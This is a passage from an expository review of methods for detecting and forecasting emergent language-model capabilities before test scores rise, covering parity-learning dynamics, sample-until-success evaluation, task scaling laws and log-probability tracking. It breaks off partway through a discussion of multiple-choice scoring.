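# Detecting hidden progress before a capability takes off

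## Why a capability can grow before tests show it

A neural network computes its outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps that bring the outputs closer to the correct ones. The average error over the training material, called the loss, usually falls smoothly, but scores on particular tasks often don't improve smoothly. A model may fail every question of some kind for most of its training, or at every size its developers have tried, and then start answering such questions correctly within a short stretch. Anyone who wants to know about a hazardous skill before a model has it therefore needs to know whether anything measurable changes while the score is still at zero, and whether that change indicates when the score will rise.

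*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay near random guessing until model size or training compute reaches some threshold, then rise far above chance, so extrapolating from the smaller models doesn't predict the rise. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then their scores jumped at 13 billion weights. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at 68 billion.

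Another case is Word in Context, a test of word meanings. Given one worked example, GPT-3 stayed at chance even at its full 175 billion weights, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion weights and without the architectural changes they had suggested. A score at chance therefore doesn't show whether a model is too small or its design is unsuited to the task.

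*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects that this definition describes only the shape of a curve and ignores the mechanisms inside the model. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), treats a claim of emergence as a claim about a sequence of models, a set of questions and a scoring rule. Some scoring rules make smooth progress look like a jump, an objection that Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) raised and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates. The sequence can consist of models of different sizes or of a single model at successive moments in its training. For the second case, there is a theory simple enough to solve with pen and paper. It predicts a slow start, when a skill is growing but ordinary tests don't yet detect it, followed by a take-off, the point at which test scores begin to rise steeply.

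### Parity

The theory concerns a small arithmetic task, computing the parity of a string of bits (zeros and ones), which is whether the string contains an even or an odd number of ones. Of the eight possible three-bit strings, four are even (000, 011, 101, 110) and four are odd (001, 010, 100, 111). Changing any single bit changes the answer, so a learner that uses only two of the three bits does no better than random guessing. This is part of why parity is hard to learn.

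Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, used a version of the parity problem with several tasks at once, introduced by Michaud and colleagues in 2023. Each input has 37 bits. Five control bits indicate which of five tasks to do, and the other 32 are random. Each task depends on a different three of those 32 bits, and the network has to learn which three from examples. Nam and colleagues call each task a skill. Skill k occurs in proportion to k^-1.6, so about 59% of the training examples are for skill 1, 20% for skill 2 and under 5% for skill 5.

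Skill strength measures how well the network has learned a skill at each point in training. It is the average, over inputs that call for the skill, of the network's output multiplied by the correct parity (+1 for even, -1 for odd). Outputs unrelated to the parity average out to zero, and perfect outputs give the maximum, S, which is the size of the numbers the network has to produce. Skill strength is a correlation and can take any value between zero and S.

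### How a product delays growth

Alongside the real network Nam and colleagues studied a much simpler model, which they call multilinear:

output = a₁b₁g₁ + a₂b₂g₂ + … + a_N b_N g_N

Here g_k is a ready-made function that computes the parity for skill k. It returns +1 or -1 when the control bits select skill k and 0 otherwise. The adjustable numbers a_k and b_k stand in for weights in the first and second layers of a network. Training only has to bring their product a_k b_k, which is the skill strength R_k, up to S.

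Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each number in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. A small change in a_k moves the output by that change times b_k, so the speed of a_k is proportional to b_k, and likewise the speed of b_k is proportional to a_k. Both speeds are also proportional to the remaining gap, S - R_k. While both numbers are tiny, each keeps the other's growth slow, and as either grows, the other speeds up. *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that applies the idea to several other phenomena, calls this dynamical feedback. According to the follow-up, if one factor starts far larger than the other, the large one barely moves, the small one grows without any feedback, and the delay disappears.

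When the two factors start equal, strength grows in proportion to the strength already there and to the strength still missing, as an epidemic does in a closed population. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

R/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R₀ - 1) · exp(-2 η P B² S T))

- R is the skill strength at time T, and R/S is that strength as a share of the maximum S.
- R₀ is the strength at the start of training, small but above zero.
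- T is training time, counted in steps.
- η is the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights.
- P is the share of training examples that exercise the skill.
- B² is a correction between 0 and 1. A real network has to discover which bits matter before it can compute g_k, and B² slows the curve down to allow for that. The bare model has no such correction, which amounts to setting it to 1.

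Nam and colleagues also solved a version in which a single weight replaces the product a_k b_k. Its strength grows fastest at the start and then levels off. Both versions use the same ready-made skills, so the product causes the delay in the original.

### What a finer measurement gains

Suppose a skill starts at 0.001 of its maximum strength. The curve then gives the time to reach any other strength, here as a fraction of the time to half strength:

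| Skill strength, share of maximum | Time taken (half strength = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.68 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 1.32 |

While a capability's strength is small, it multiplies by a constant factor per step, so every tenfold rise takes equally long. A test that detects nothing below 10% first registers the capability after two thirds of the time has passed, while a test that can detect 1% registers it after one third. Each tenfold improvement in a test's sensitivity therefore adds the same amount of notice.

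The cost of that notice rises faster than the notice does. The random error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so a tenfold finer reading needs a hundred times as many. Nam and colleagues averaged over 20,000 samples per skill, every 50 steps. If the outputs scattered as widely as the target values, that would leave a random error of about 0.7% of the maximum, and a strength of 1% would be hard to tell from zero. (Early in training the outputs are much smaller, and so is the error.)

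An ordinary test can miss a capability when the model's success rate, the probability that one attempt at a task passes its check, is low. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts will score zero on a test of 100 attempts about nine times out of ten. An evaluation's resolution is the smallest success rate, or difference between success rates, that it can detect.

In the multilinear model, two early readings are also enough to estimate when the strength will reach half its maximum, provided the readings are accurate and the growth rate stays the same. For example, if the strength is 0.2% of the maximum at step 1,000 and 0.4% at step 2,000, it is doubling every thousand steps and will reach half its maximum at about step 9,900.

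### The forecast that Nam and colleagues made

Setting B² to 1/22 made the curve fit a real two-layer network with 1,000 hidden neurons, trained on a single skill. The same value was then used to compute curves for five skills, without fitting anything to the later four. In at least ten runs, networks that learned all five skills together took off at about the predicted times.

Time in the formula is always multiplied by P, so a skill that is half as common takes twice as long. With frequencies falling as k^-1.6, skill 2 takes about 3 times as long as skill 1, skill 3 about 6 times and skill 5 about 13 times. The same rule held for a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, in five runs where frequency fell more steeply.

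The fit was worse near the top of the curve, where real networks took longer to reach full strength. Several hidden neurons contribute to one skill, and each follows its own S-shaped curve. Nam and colleagues show this with the eight strings of three-bit parity and a network of three hidden neurons: two of the neurons finish at about the same time, and the third takes roughly twice as long. An early warning does not depend on the top of the curve.

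Another mismatch is more troubling for early detection. When data is scarce but training time is not, skill strength in the extended model rises gradually with the number of examples of the skill, reaching its maximum at 800. In real networks it rose more abruptly. Nam and colleagues suspect that a network treats a handful of examples of a rare skill as noise among examples of common skills. If so, the first examples have little measurable effect.

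### Limits of the model

Skill strength differs from accuracy. In the bare model, the output is the correct parity multiplied by the skill strength, so its sign is right whenever the strength is above zero. A test that scored only the sign would show perfect accuracy from the first step, with no slow start. To explain a flat test score while strength grows, we have to assume that something else disturbs the output.

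If random noise has a standard deviation of half the maximum strength, the sign is correct 50.8% of the time at 1% strength, and it takes about 15,000 answers to distinguish that from guessing. Accuracy rises to 58% at 10% strength and 84% at half strength. With noise a fifth as large, accuracy already reaches 84% at 10% strength. The delay between growth and a higher test score therefore depends heavily on the noise, which the multilinear model leaves out.

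The model also has separate skills built in and takes their frequencies as known. Nam and colleagues defend this for their own task by conjecturing that common skills finish growing before rare ones have properly begun, so the skills hardly interfere with one another even in a network that has to discover them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) gives some reason for caution. It compares networks trained on the same kind of parity problem with two simple theories, one in which a skill's timing depends on its own frequency and a "Domino" model in which completing one skill sets off the next. For the best-performing training settings, the measured improvement with training time and network size tended to fall between the two predictions.

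*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) separates the effects of frequency and component skills more directly. Among 64 unconnected two-bit parity tasks, the more frequent ones tended to be learned earlier, with a rank correlation of -0.80 between frequency and learning time (-1 would mean the tasks were learned exactly in order of frequency). Where tasks built on one another, frequency no longer determined the order, because a skill becomes easier to learn once its component skills have been learned. Most language model skills of practical interest presumably have component skills, and nobody has a list of their frequencies.

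### Forecasts within a run and across sizes

The multilinear curve describes one model over time, while Wei and colleagues defined emergence over a series of models of different sizes. Forecasting when a skill will take off in a training run that is under way is therefore a separate problem from forecasting how large a model must be to have the skill at all. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, calls the two directions, training time and model size, orthogonal, and evidence about one can mislead about the other.

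In Nam and colleagues' networks, a skill takes about four hidden neurons. By their formula, a fully trained network with ten neurons learns skills 1 and 2 completely and skill 3 to half strength, and has exactly zero strength in skills 4 and 5. In ten actual runs at that width, skill 5 stayed at 0.0 every time, and skill 4 did in nine. In the other run, the network learned skill 4 but not skill 3. So in this theory, a skill starts slowly as training time increases, but not as network size increases. A small network that has finished training may have no trace of a skill that a larger one will have, and then even a very sensitive test can't detect it. Published curves for language models combine the effects of size and training because, as Wei and colleagues point out, larger models have generally also used more training compute.

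A trend across model sizes doesn't show when a capability will take off in a particular training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines Pythia, a family of open language models with ten training runs at each size. The runs differ in their seed, the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Larger models acquired a given capability more often and, on average, earlier, but the timing varied from seed to seed. The order in which models learn skills looks more regular. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) ranks tasks by when each of ten language models first reached 80% on them, and the rankings agreed closely, with correlations mostly above 0.7. A developer can use this order to anticipate which skill will come next, but not how many training steps it will take to appear.

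### Three views of the slow start

When a score is flat, evaluators can measure the model's outputs more finely. They can sample very large numbers of attempts until one succeeds, or read the log-probability, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), a study of small transformers trained on arithmetic, sorting and copying tasks, log-probability reached its halfway mark 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50%, typically while accuracy was still between 0 and 15%. Wei and colleagues had seen a similar pattern across model sizes. On six tasks, the probability of the correct answer improved among small models whose scores were still near chance, though they said this did not let them predict the size at which the scores would rise.

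Other researchers look inside the network for a component that forms before the capability that depends on it, or for a quantity that changes steadily while the test score stays flat. Such progress measures exist for parity. Zhao still lists forecasting a threshold from internal variables as an open problem, but Howe reports doing this for individual training runs of small language models.

Sceptics argue that even precise measurements of early progress cannot predict when a capability will take off. The calculation from two readings works because the growth rate in the multilinear model never changes. In a network where one skill cannot develop until another has, or where growth stops before the skill is useful, the same two readings show that something is growing but cannot date a take-off. Howe proposes a standard for settling such disputes. A forecaster must name a time in advance, with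 a tested margin of error, and report how often the forecasts give a false alarm, meaning a warning in a run where the capability never arrives. Howe judged that earlier indicators had not met this standard and amounted to "weather lore".

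## The case for sampling until the model succeeds

A score of zero may mean only that the model had too few attempts for a low success rate to show up. If small models occasionally solve a task, and larger ones solve it more often, sampling more attempts will reveal this gradual improvement.

### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early forecast that relies on this idea. It uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems in which a model writes a Python function and a computer runs the function against several checks. OpenAI measured how often smaller models solved the problems, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, and extrapolated to GPT-4. It registered its predictions before the training run finished, using only information available before the run. The formula was

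-(average of log(success rate)) = α · C^-k

where C is training compute, α and k are positive constants fitted to the smaller models, and the average runs over a group of problems. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI plotted. Predictions for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

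OpenAI had to exclude the hardest problems because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one problem that one small model never solved would ruin the average. It kept only problems that every model had solved at least once within some large number of samples. It conjectured that the formula holds for the remaining problems too, but called very low rates "difficult or impossible to estimate". An evaluator looking for a skill that tests do not yet detect would care most about those excluded problems. The forecast is good evidence that measured low success rates can be extrapolated a long way, but it provides no evidence about problems that the small models never solved.

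### How PassUntil works

OpenAI did not publish its sample budget or the sizes of its models. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, attempted the same kind of forecast in the open, with a procedure they call PassUntil. For each question it goes as follows:

1. Sample one answer from the model and check it straight away.
2. Continue until r answers have passed. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2.
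3. Count the attempts, K, and take r/K as the success rate.
4. Give up at a cap, which was 10,000 attempts on HumanEval and 100,000 on the other tasks.

Harder questions get more attempts. If sampling stops at the first success (r = 1), a question the model answers correctly half the time takes two attempts on average, and one it answers correctly once in 10,000 tries takes 10,000. With a fixed number of attempts, an evaluator must either miss the hard questions or waste most of the attempts on easy ones. The "infinite resolution" in the paper's title holds only without a cap on attempts. With a cap of 100,000, a question with a true success rate of 1 in 100,000 produces no success in about 37% of runs.

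Before training any models of their own, Hu and colleagues tested four small public models on two tasks, sampling up to 10,000 answers per question. In Emoji Movie, the model has to name the film that a row of emojis describes, and Date Understanding requires simple reasoning about dates. Both tasks are hard for models of that size, but the models got most of the questions right at least once.

Hu and colleagues argue against calculating the success rate from the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct answer instead of sampling, because a question may have many correct answers. Even a single answer can be written as several different sequences of tokens (the words or pieces of words that models produce). GPT-4's vocabulary, for example, has at least three ways to write "123".

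### From falling loss to rising success

The loss of a language model falls with its number of weights, N, along a well-established curve:

loss = c · N^-a + L₀

Here c and a are positive constants, and L₀ is the part of the loss that increasing the model's size cannot remove. Hu and colleagues derived a law for success rates from this curve. The loss on one token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so that probability is exp(-loss). The probability of getting every token in the answer right is the product of these probabilities, which equals exp(-the sum of the token losses).

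The derivation then makes three simplifying assumptions. One particular wording accounts for nearly all the correct answers, a large enough model could get every token right (so L₀ is zero), and the loss on every token falls with the same exponent a. With these assumptions,

success rate = exp(-c · N^-a)

where c is now the sum of the constants for all the tokens, and is larger for longer or harder answers. This is the task scaling law. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives -log(success rate) = c · N^-a, and taking the logarithm again gives

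log(-log(success rate)) = log c - a · log N

The left-hand side is a straight line with slope -a when plotted against log N. An evaluator can draw this line through the rates of a few small models and extend it to a larger model.

Suppose a = 0.5 and a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, so that -log(success rate) is 9.21. Ten times as many weights divide this number by the square root of ten, which gives 2.91 and a success rate of about 5%. A hundred times as many divide it by ten, for a rate of about 40%. If the answer is 50 tokens long and all tokens are equally hard, the probabilities are:

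| Model size | Each token correct | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 83% | 0.01% |
| 10× | 94% | 5% |
| 100× | 98% | 40% |
| 1,000× | 99.4% | 75% |

In 100 attempts, these models would typically succeed 0, 5, 40 and 75 times. The scores look like a take-off, although the loss on each token falls by the same factor with each increase in model size. The delay comes from multiplying token probabilities together. In the multilinear model of parity, a product of two weights also delayed growth, but during training rather than as models got larger.

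The formula also predicts how much extra sampling helps. In the same example, a test that can detect a success rate of 1% first detects the skill in a model four times as large as the one in the top row. A test that can detect 0.01% finds it in the top-row model, but needs roughly a hundred times as many attempts. Another tenfold increase in sampling extends detection only to a model 0.64 times the size of the top-row model, where the rate is 0.001%. At a tenth of the size, the rate is about 2 in 10 trillion, which is too low to find by sampling. Across model sizes, the task scaling law therefore gives less extra notice for each tenfold gain in sensitivity, whereas the multilinear model predicted the same extra notice each time for a single training run.

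### Predicting a model with 2.4 billion weights

Hu and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 0.03 to 1.5 billion weights, and used them to predict the performance of a seventh with 2.4 billion. All had similar proportions and about 20 tokens of training text per weight. They trained two such series, one on code and the other on a mixture of code and general text.

When a model's true success rate is a fraction of a percent, a few questions that it can get right by accident or by copying can hide all the real improvement. Hu and colleagues therefore removed nine of the 50 Emoji Movie questions because the film's title was a common word such as "it", which models of any size produce by accident. They also removed three of the 50 Date Understanding questions because a model could copy the answer from the question.

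The predictions came from two kinds of fit. A dataset-level fit averages the success rates over all questions and draws one line through the averages. An instance-level fit draws a separate curve for each question and averages the predictions afterwards, because success rates rise at very different speeds on different questions. On one easy HumanEval problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% in the smallest model to 80% in the 1.5-billion-weight model. On a hard one, the three smallest models never succeeded and the 1.5-billion-weight one reached 0.8%. Averaging the two hides progress on the hard problem until the easy one has almost no room left to improve.

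(The rates published for these two problems are all multiples of 1/1,600. That suggests a fixed 1,600 attempts per problem, since r/K with r = 1 or 2 cannot produce a value like 0.568.)

Many hard questions had too few successes to fit a curve. For those, Hu and colleagues predicted the model's loss on the correct answer and converted it into a success rate, using the relationship between the two that they had found on easier questions. The predictions for individual questions therefore don't depend only on sampling.

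| Task and training data | Measured rate | Dataset-level prediction | Error | Instance-level prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% | +9.3% | 5.987% | -0.05% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | +21.3% | 4.402% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | +9.0% | 0.352% | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.2608% | 0.2381% | -8.7% | 0.3112% | +19.3% |

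The errors are relative to the measured rate. The abstract's headline figure of 0.05% is the best of the paper's eight results and must be partly luck, because the measured rate is itself an estimate from samples, and even 10,000 attempts on every HumanEval problem would leave a random error of 0.2 or 0.3% in it. The dataset-level errors of 9 to 21% are a fairer guide to what sampling achieves without using the loss. On Emoji Movie, the instance-level fit did worse than the simple one.

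Hu and colleagues also extrapolated only a short way, to a model with 1.6 times as many weights as the largest model in the fit and about 2.5 times the training compute, whereas OpenAI had extrapolated a thousandfold. On Date Understanding and Emoji Movie, the predicted model still succeeded less than 0.4% of the time, so it too would most likely have scored zero on an ordinary test with one attempt per question. Hu and colleagues showed that a skill can be tracked, and its growth predicted, during the slow start. They did not predict a take-off on those two tasks, and they report other tasks on which success rises faster than the task scaling law allows.

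Heavy sampling did not always find something, either. On three of eight further tasks, the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts.

### A biased estimate

The estimate r/K is a maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning that it is the success rate under which the observed number of attempts would have been most probable. But its average over many repetitions is higher than the true rate. With r = 1 and a true rate p, the average is

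p · ln(1/p) / (1 - p)

For a true rate of 1 in 10,000, this comes to 9.2 in 10,000, about nine times too high. Lucky early successes cause the excess. On average, the first attempt passes in one of every 10,000 runs, giving an estimate of 100%, and this outcome alone adds an amount equal to the true rate to the average. The median estimate is much closer, at about 1.4 times the true rate.

Averaging over many questions does not remove this inflation, because the average of many inflated estimates is still inflated. The inflation also shrinks as the success rate rises, from a factor of nine at 0.01% to 4.7 at 1% and 2.6 at 10%. It therefore raises the estimates for small models more than those for large ones, which makes the fitted line too flat. A forecaster who used r = 1 without a correction would tend to underestimate growth.

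Statisticians have long known about this problem. Mendo (2010), in *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling*, traces the practice of sampling until a fixed number of successes to J. B. S. Haldane in 1945. *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007) warns that the bias may be considerable when the required number of successes, r, is small, and Hu and colleagues used the smallest possible values, 1 and 2. The standard correction replaces r/K with (r - 1)/(K - 1), which has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate under this stopping rule, according to *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling* (2010). The correction requires r to be at least 2, because with r = 1 it gives zero however soon the success comes. When r is 2, the uncorrected estimate, 2/K, is on average about double the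 true rate at low rates. Using 1/(K - 1) instead removes the bias without extra samples, as long as the cap does not interfere.

A single success is more useful for estimating the logarithm of the rate, which is what the task scaling law requires. van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and efficient log-likelihood estimation with inverse binomial sampling*, faced the same problem in cognitive science, where researchers need to know how often a simulation reproduces a choice that a person made. They stop at the first success and estimate log p as

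-(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K - 1))

or as zero if the first attempt succeeds. This estimate is unbiased at every rate, and its standard deviation never exceeds 1.28. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, where -log p is 9.21, one success therefore fixes that number to within about 14%. No fixed number of attempts can give an unbiased estimate of log p. Van Opheusden and colleagues compare the situation to losing 100 bets on a slot machine. The gambler cannot tell whether the machine pays out 1% of the time, 0.1% or never, and on a logarithmic scale these possibilities are very far apart.

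### Cost and guessing

Waiting for r successes takes r/p attempts on average, where p is the model's success rate per attempt. With r = 2 and a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 20,000 attempts per question, twice the cap Hu and colleagues set for HumanEval. A more precise estimate of the rate requires more attempts, because its relative error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of r. An error of 10% requires about 100 successes, which takes about a million attempts at this rate.

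Drawing that many samples is practical when each answer is as short as a film title. If each attempt takes an AI agent an hour, 20,000 attempts at one task would take more than two years of running time, so some researchers look for methods that don't require waiting for a success.

Sampling until the model succeeds is impractical on multiple-choice questions. With four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time, so the first success comes after about four attempts on average even if the model has no skill. If a model knows the answer once in 10,000 attempts and guesses otherwise, its success rate is 25.0075%. Distinguishing this from 25% takes more than 100 million attempts, while on an open-ended question the same skill would produce a first success after 10,000 attempts on average. Hu and colleagues therefore restrict PassUntil to tasks on which random guessing almost never succeeds.

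### Predicting many attempts from a few

More recently, researchers have tried to use fewer samples. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) considers an evaluator who can run only a few dozen attempts per problem but wants to know pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for k in the hundreds or thousands. A company with hundreds of millions of users has this problem when it wants to know whether anyone will get a model to comply with a forbidden request.

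For a single problem with success rate p, pass@k is 1 - (1 - p)^k. For a set of problems, the average success rate doesn't determine pass@k. If a model solves every problem 1% of the time, its pass@100 is 63%. If it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others, its average is still 1%, but its pass@100 is only 1%. The evaluator therefore has to estimate how success rates are spread over the problems, especially near zero.

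A common shortcut is to compute pass@k for small k and extend a straight line on logarithmic axes. Kazdan and colleagues found that this often predicts pass rates above 100%. The points on the line all come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and the straight line may hold only for large k. An older alternative, which sorts the problems into bins by observed success rate and fits a curve to the bins, underestimated pass@k at large k.

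Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two adjustable numbers. They choose the two numbers that make the observed counts of successes and failures most probable, then calculate pass@k from the result. They also give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the problem with the fewest attempts, because more attempts at easy problems add little information about pass@k at large k.

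The test used 10,000 recorded attempts per problem on programming contests, competition mathematics and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The researchers predicted pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000 from a small part of the record, then compared the predictions with the full record. Their method's predictions were the closest across models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the older methods' error.

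In a simulation with 64 artificial problems and 256 attempts in total, the typical error in pass@1,000 was about 0.4 percentage points when attempts were spread evenly and 0.2 when they were directed at the hard problems. The method with bins had errors of about 17 and 5 points, respectively. The simulation was favourable, however, because the success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is itself a beta distribution.

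The method has a serious weakness for detecting a slow start, because it relies partly on the pattern of successes on easier problems to estimate success rates on hard ones. If a model fails every attempt on every problem, the best-fitting success rate is zero. Kazdan and colleagues also found in further simulations that directing attempts at the hard problems brings little benefit when most problems are hard, as they are before a take-off. The method is more useful for a broad set of tasks, some of which the model has already begun to solve.

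### Forecasting scores from training compute

Kazdan and colleagues predict the results of more attempts by the same model. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, asked whether taking more attempts also makes larger models easier to predict. They sampled answers to 128 school mathematics problems and 128 competition problems from the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion weights, at several points in training. To the results they fitted

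-log(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

where C is training compute and E₀ is a part that more compute does not remove. On the school problems with k = 1, E₀ was about 2, which means that the fitted success rate would level off near 14% however much compute went into training. With about 100 attempts it fell to practically zero. The exponent α rose from 0.12 at k = 1 to 0.38 at k = 10,000, so the curves also became steeper. Hu and colleagues had assumed that nothing like E₀ remains. In these fits, the assumption holds for many attempts at a problem but not for one.

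Forecasts did not reach further ahead when models got more attempts at each problem. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the formula only to lower-compute models and used it to predict the highest-compute one. With k at 1 or 100, the prediction became reliable once the fit included a model with about a hundredth of the target's compute, and the error in -log(pass@k) was then about 10%. With k at 10,000, the fit needed a model with about a thirtieth of the target's compute, and the error was larger.

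Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, dropped E₀ altogether and fitted ordinary benchmark scores with

-log(accuracy) = A / C^α

This is the task scaling law with compute in place of model size. The researchers made 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion weights, and used twelve benchmarks. For multiple-choice tests, they measured the guessing level on ten very small models, then rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as zero. Rescaling makes it possible to fit the curve to these tests, but it does not restore the resolution lost to guessing.

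They fitted the formula to runs below a compute limit and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, or 4.7% of the score. A more complicated curve with a bend in it did slightly worse, at 2.5 points. Single benchmarks varied a good deal:

| Benchmark | Error in percentage points | Error relative to the score |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.5 | 0.6% |
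| HumanEval | 1.7 | 5.1% |
| LBPP (programming) | 1.5 | 13.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.6 | 9.7% |

Krajewski and colleagues also compared this direct approach with the more common two-stage one, which predicts the model's loss from compute and then the score from the loss. The direct formula had an average error of 2.0%, and the two-stage versions had average errors above 6%, even though they often fitted the smaller models better. Krajewski and colleagues think that errors from the first stage grow in the second. They also extended the formula to repeated attempts on HumanEval. When fitted to smaller runs and at most 32 attempts, it predicted the held-out pass rates with an average error of 2.8 points.

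These results make it more plausible that scores follow a smooth curve, but they provide little evidence about the slow start. When fitting the formula to the smaller runs, Krajewski and colleagues left out every score less than 5 percentage points above chance, because such scores varied too much and disturbed the fit. They found that extrapolation became reliable only above some amount of compute, which varied by task. They also trained a set of models on general web text alone, and those models stayed at chance in code and mathematics, which they attribute to the training data. A forecaster who took those scores for the start of a slow rise would have expected more compute to improve them, but more compute spent on the same text might never do so.

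## The case for tracking the log-probability of the correct answer

Sampling reveals a skill only when the model succeeds. An evaluator who has the correct answer can calculate how likely the model is to write it without waiting for a success.

The evaluator joins the question and the correct answer into one text and runs the model over it once. At every position, the model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The evaluator takes the logarithm of the probability given to each token of the correct answer and adds these logarithms up. If the answer has three tokens with probabilities of 50%, 10% and 20%, the logarithms are -0.69, -2.30 and -1.61. They add up to -4.61, the logarithm of 1%, so the model would write exactly this answer about once in a hundred attempts.

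The log-probability of the correct answer can be measured even if the model never produces that answer, however small the probability is. An answer with a probability of one in a trillion has a log-probability of -27.6, which is no harder to measure than the -4.61 of an answer with a probability of one in a hundred. Finding the one-in-a-trillion answer by sampling would take about a trillion attempts. However, the evaluator needs a written correct answer and access to the model's probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model often withhold.

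### Steady gains per token, sudden gains per answer

The best-known argument for smoother measures is in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). It relies on the same multiplication of token probabilities as the task scaling law. If a model gets each token right with probability p, an exact-match test, which gives credit only when all L tokens are right, has an expected score of about p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

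| Each token correct | Wrong tokens per answer | Log-probability of the answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | -12.0 | 0.0006% |
| 50% | 5 | -6.9 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | -3.6 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 1 | -1.1 | 35% |

The model's probability of producing each correct token rises by 20 percentage points from each row to the next. Between the first two rows, the log-probability of the full answer rises by five, but the model would typically still score zero on an exact-match test of 100 questions.

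The formula p^L assumes that the tokens are equally hard and independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens are not independent and use the formula as an approximation. Tracking log-probability requires neither assumption. The model predicts each token given the correct earlier tokens, so the product of the correct tokens' probabilities is exactly the probability that the model writes the whole answer.

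Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument by having four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that must change to correct the answer, and the improvement became smooth. With more test questions, they found that every model scored above chance even on exact match, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^L predicts.

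In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the emergent abilities that annotators identified appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That percentage isn't adjusted for how often BIG-Bench uses those two scores. In a more direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities that a model gives to the options.

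### From log-probability to a multiple-choice score

A year later, Schaeffer and a different group of co-authors found that a smooth score does not make multiple-choice results predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), they followed individual questions through the calculation that turns a log-probability into a test result:

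1. Take the log-probability of the correct choice, with the model's whole vocabulary as the alternatives.
2. Convert it into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed choices. This gives the correct choice's share.
4. Score 1 if the correct choice has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

Here is an invented question with four choices, answered by two models:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
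|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct choice | -3.2 | -2.5 |
| Probability of the correct choice | 4% | 8% |
| Probabilities of the wrong choices | 3%, 2%, 1% | 10%, 1%, 1% |
| Correct choice's share | 40% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives the correct choice twice the probability that the smaller model does, but gets the question wrong because it gives one of the wrong choices an even higher probability.

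To find out how often this matters, Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, common sense, reading and general knowledge. The families included Pythia, with eight sizes at eight points in training each, and Cerebras-GPT, with seven sizes. For each question, they measured how closely the score followed training compute across the models in a family, and repeated this for each step of the calculation.

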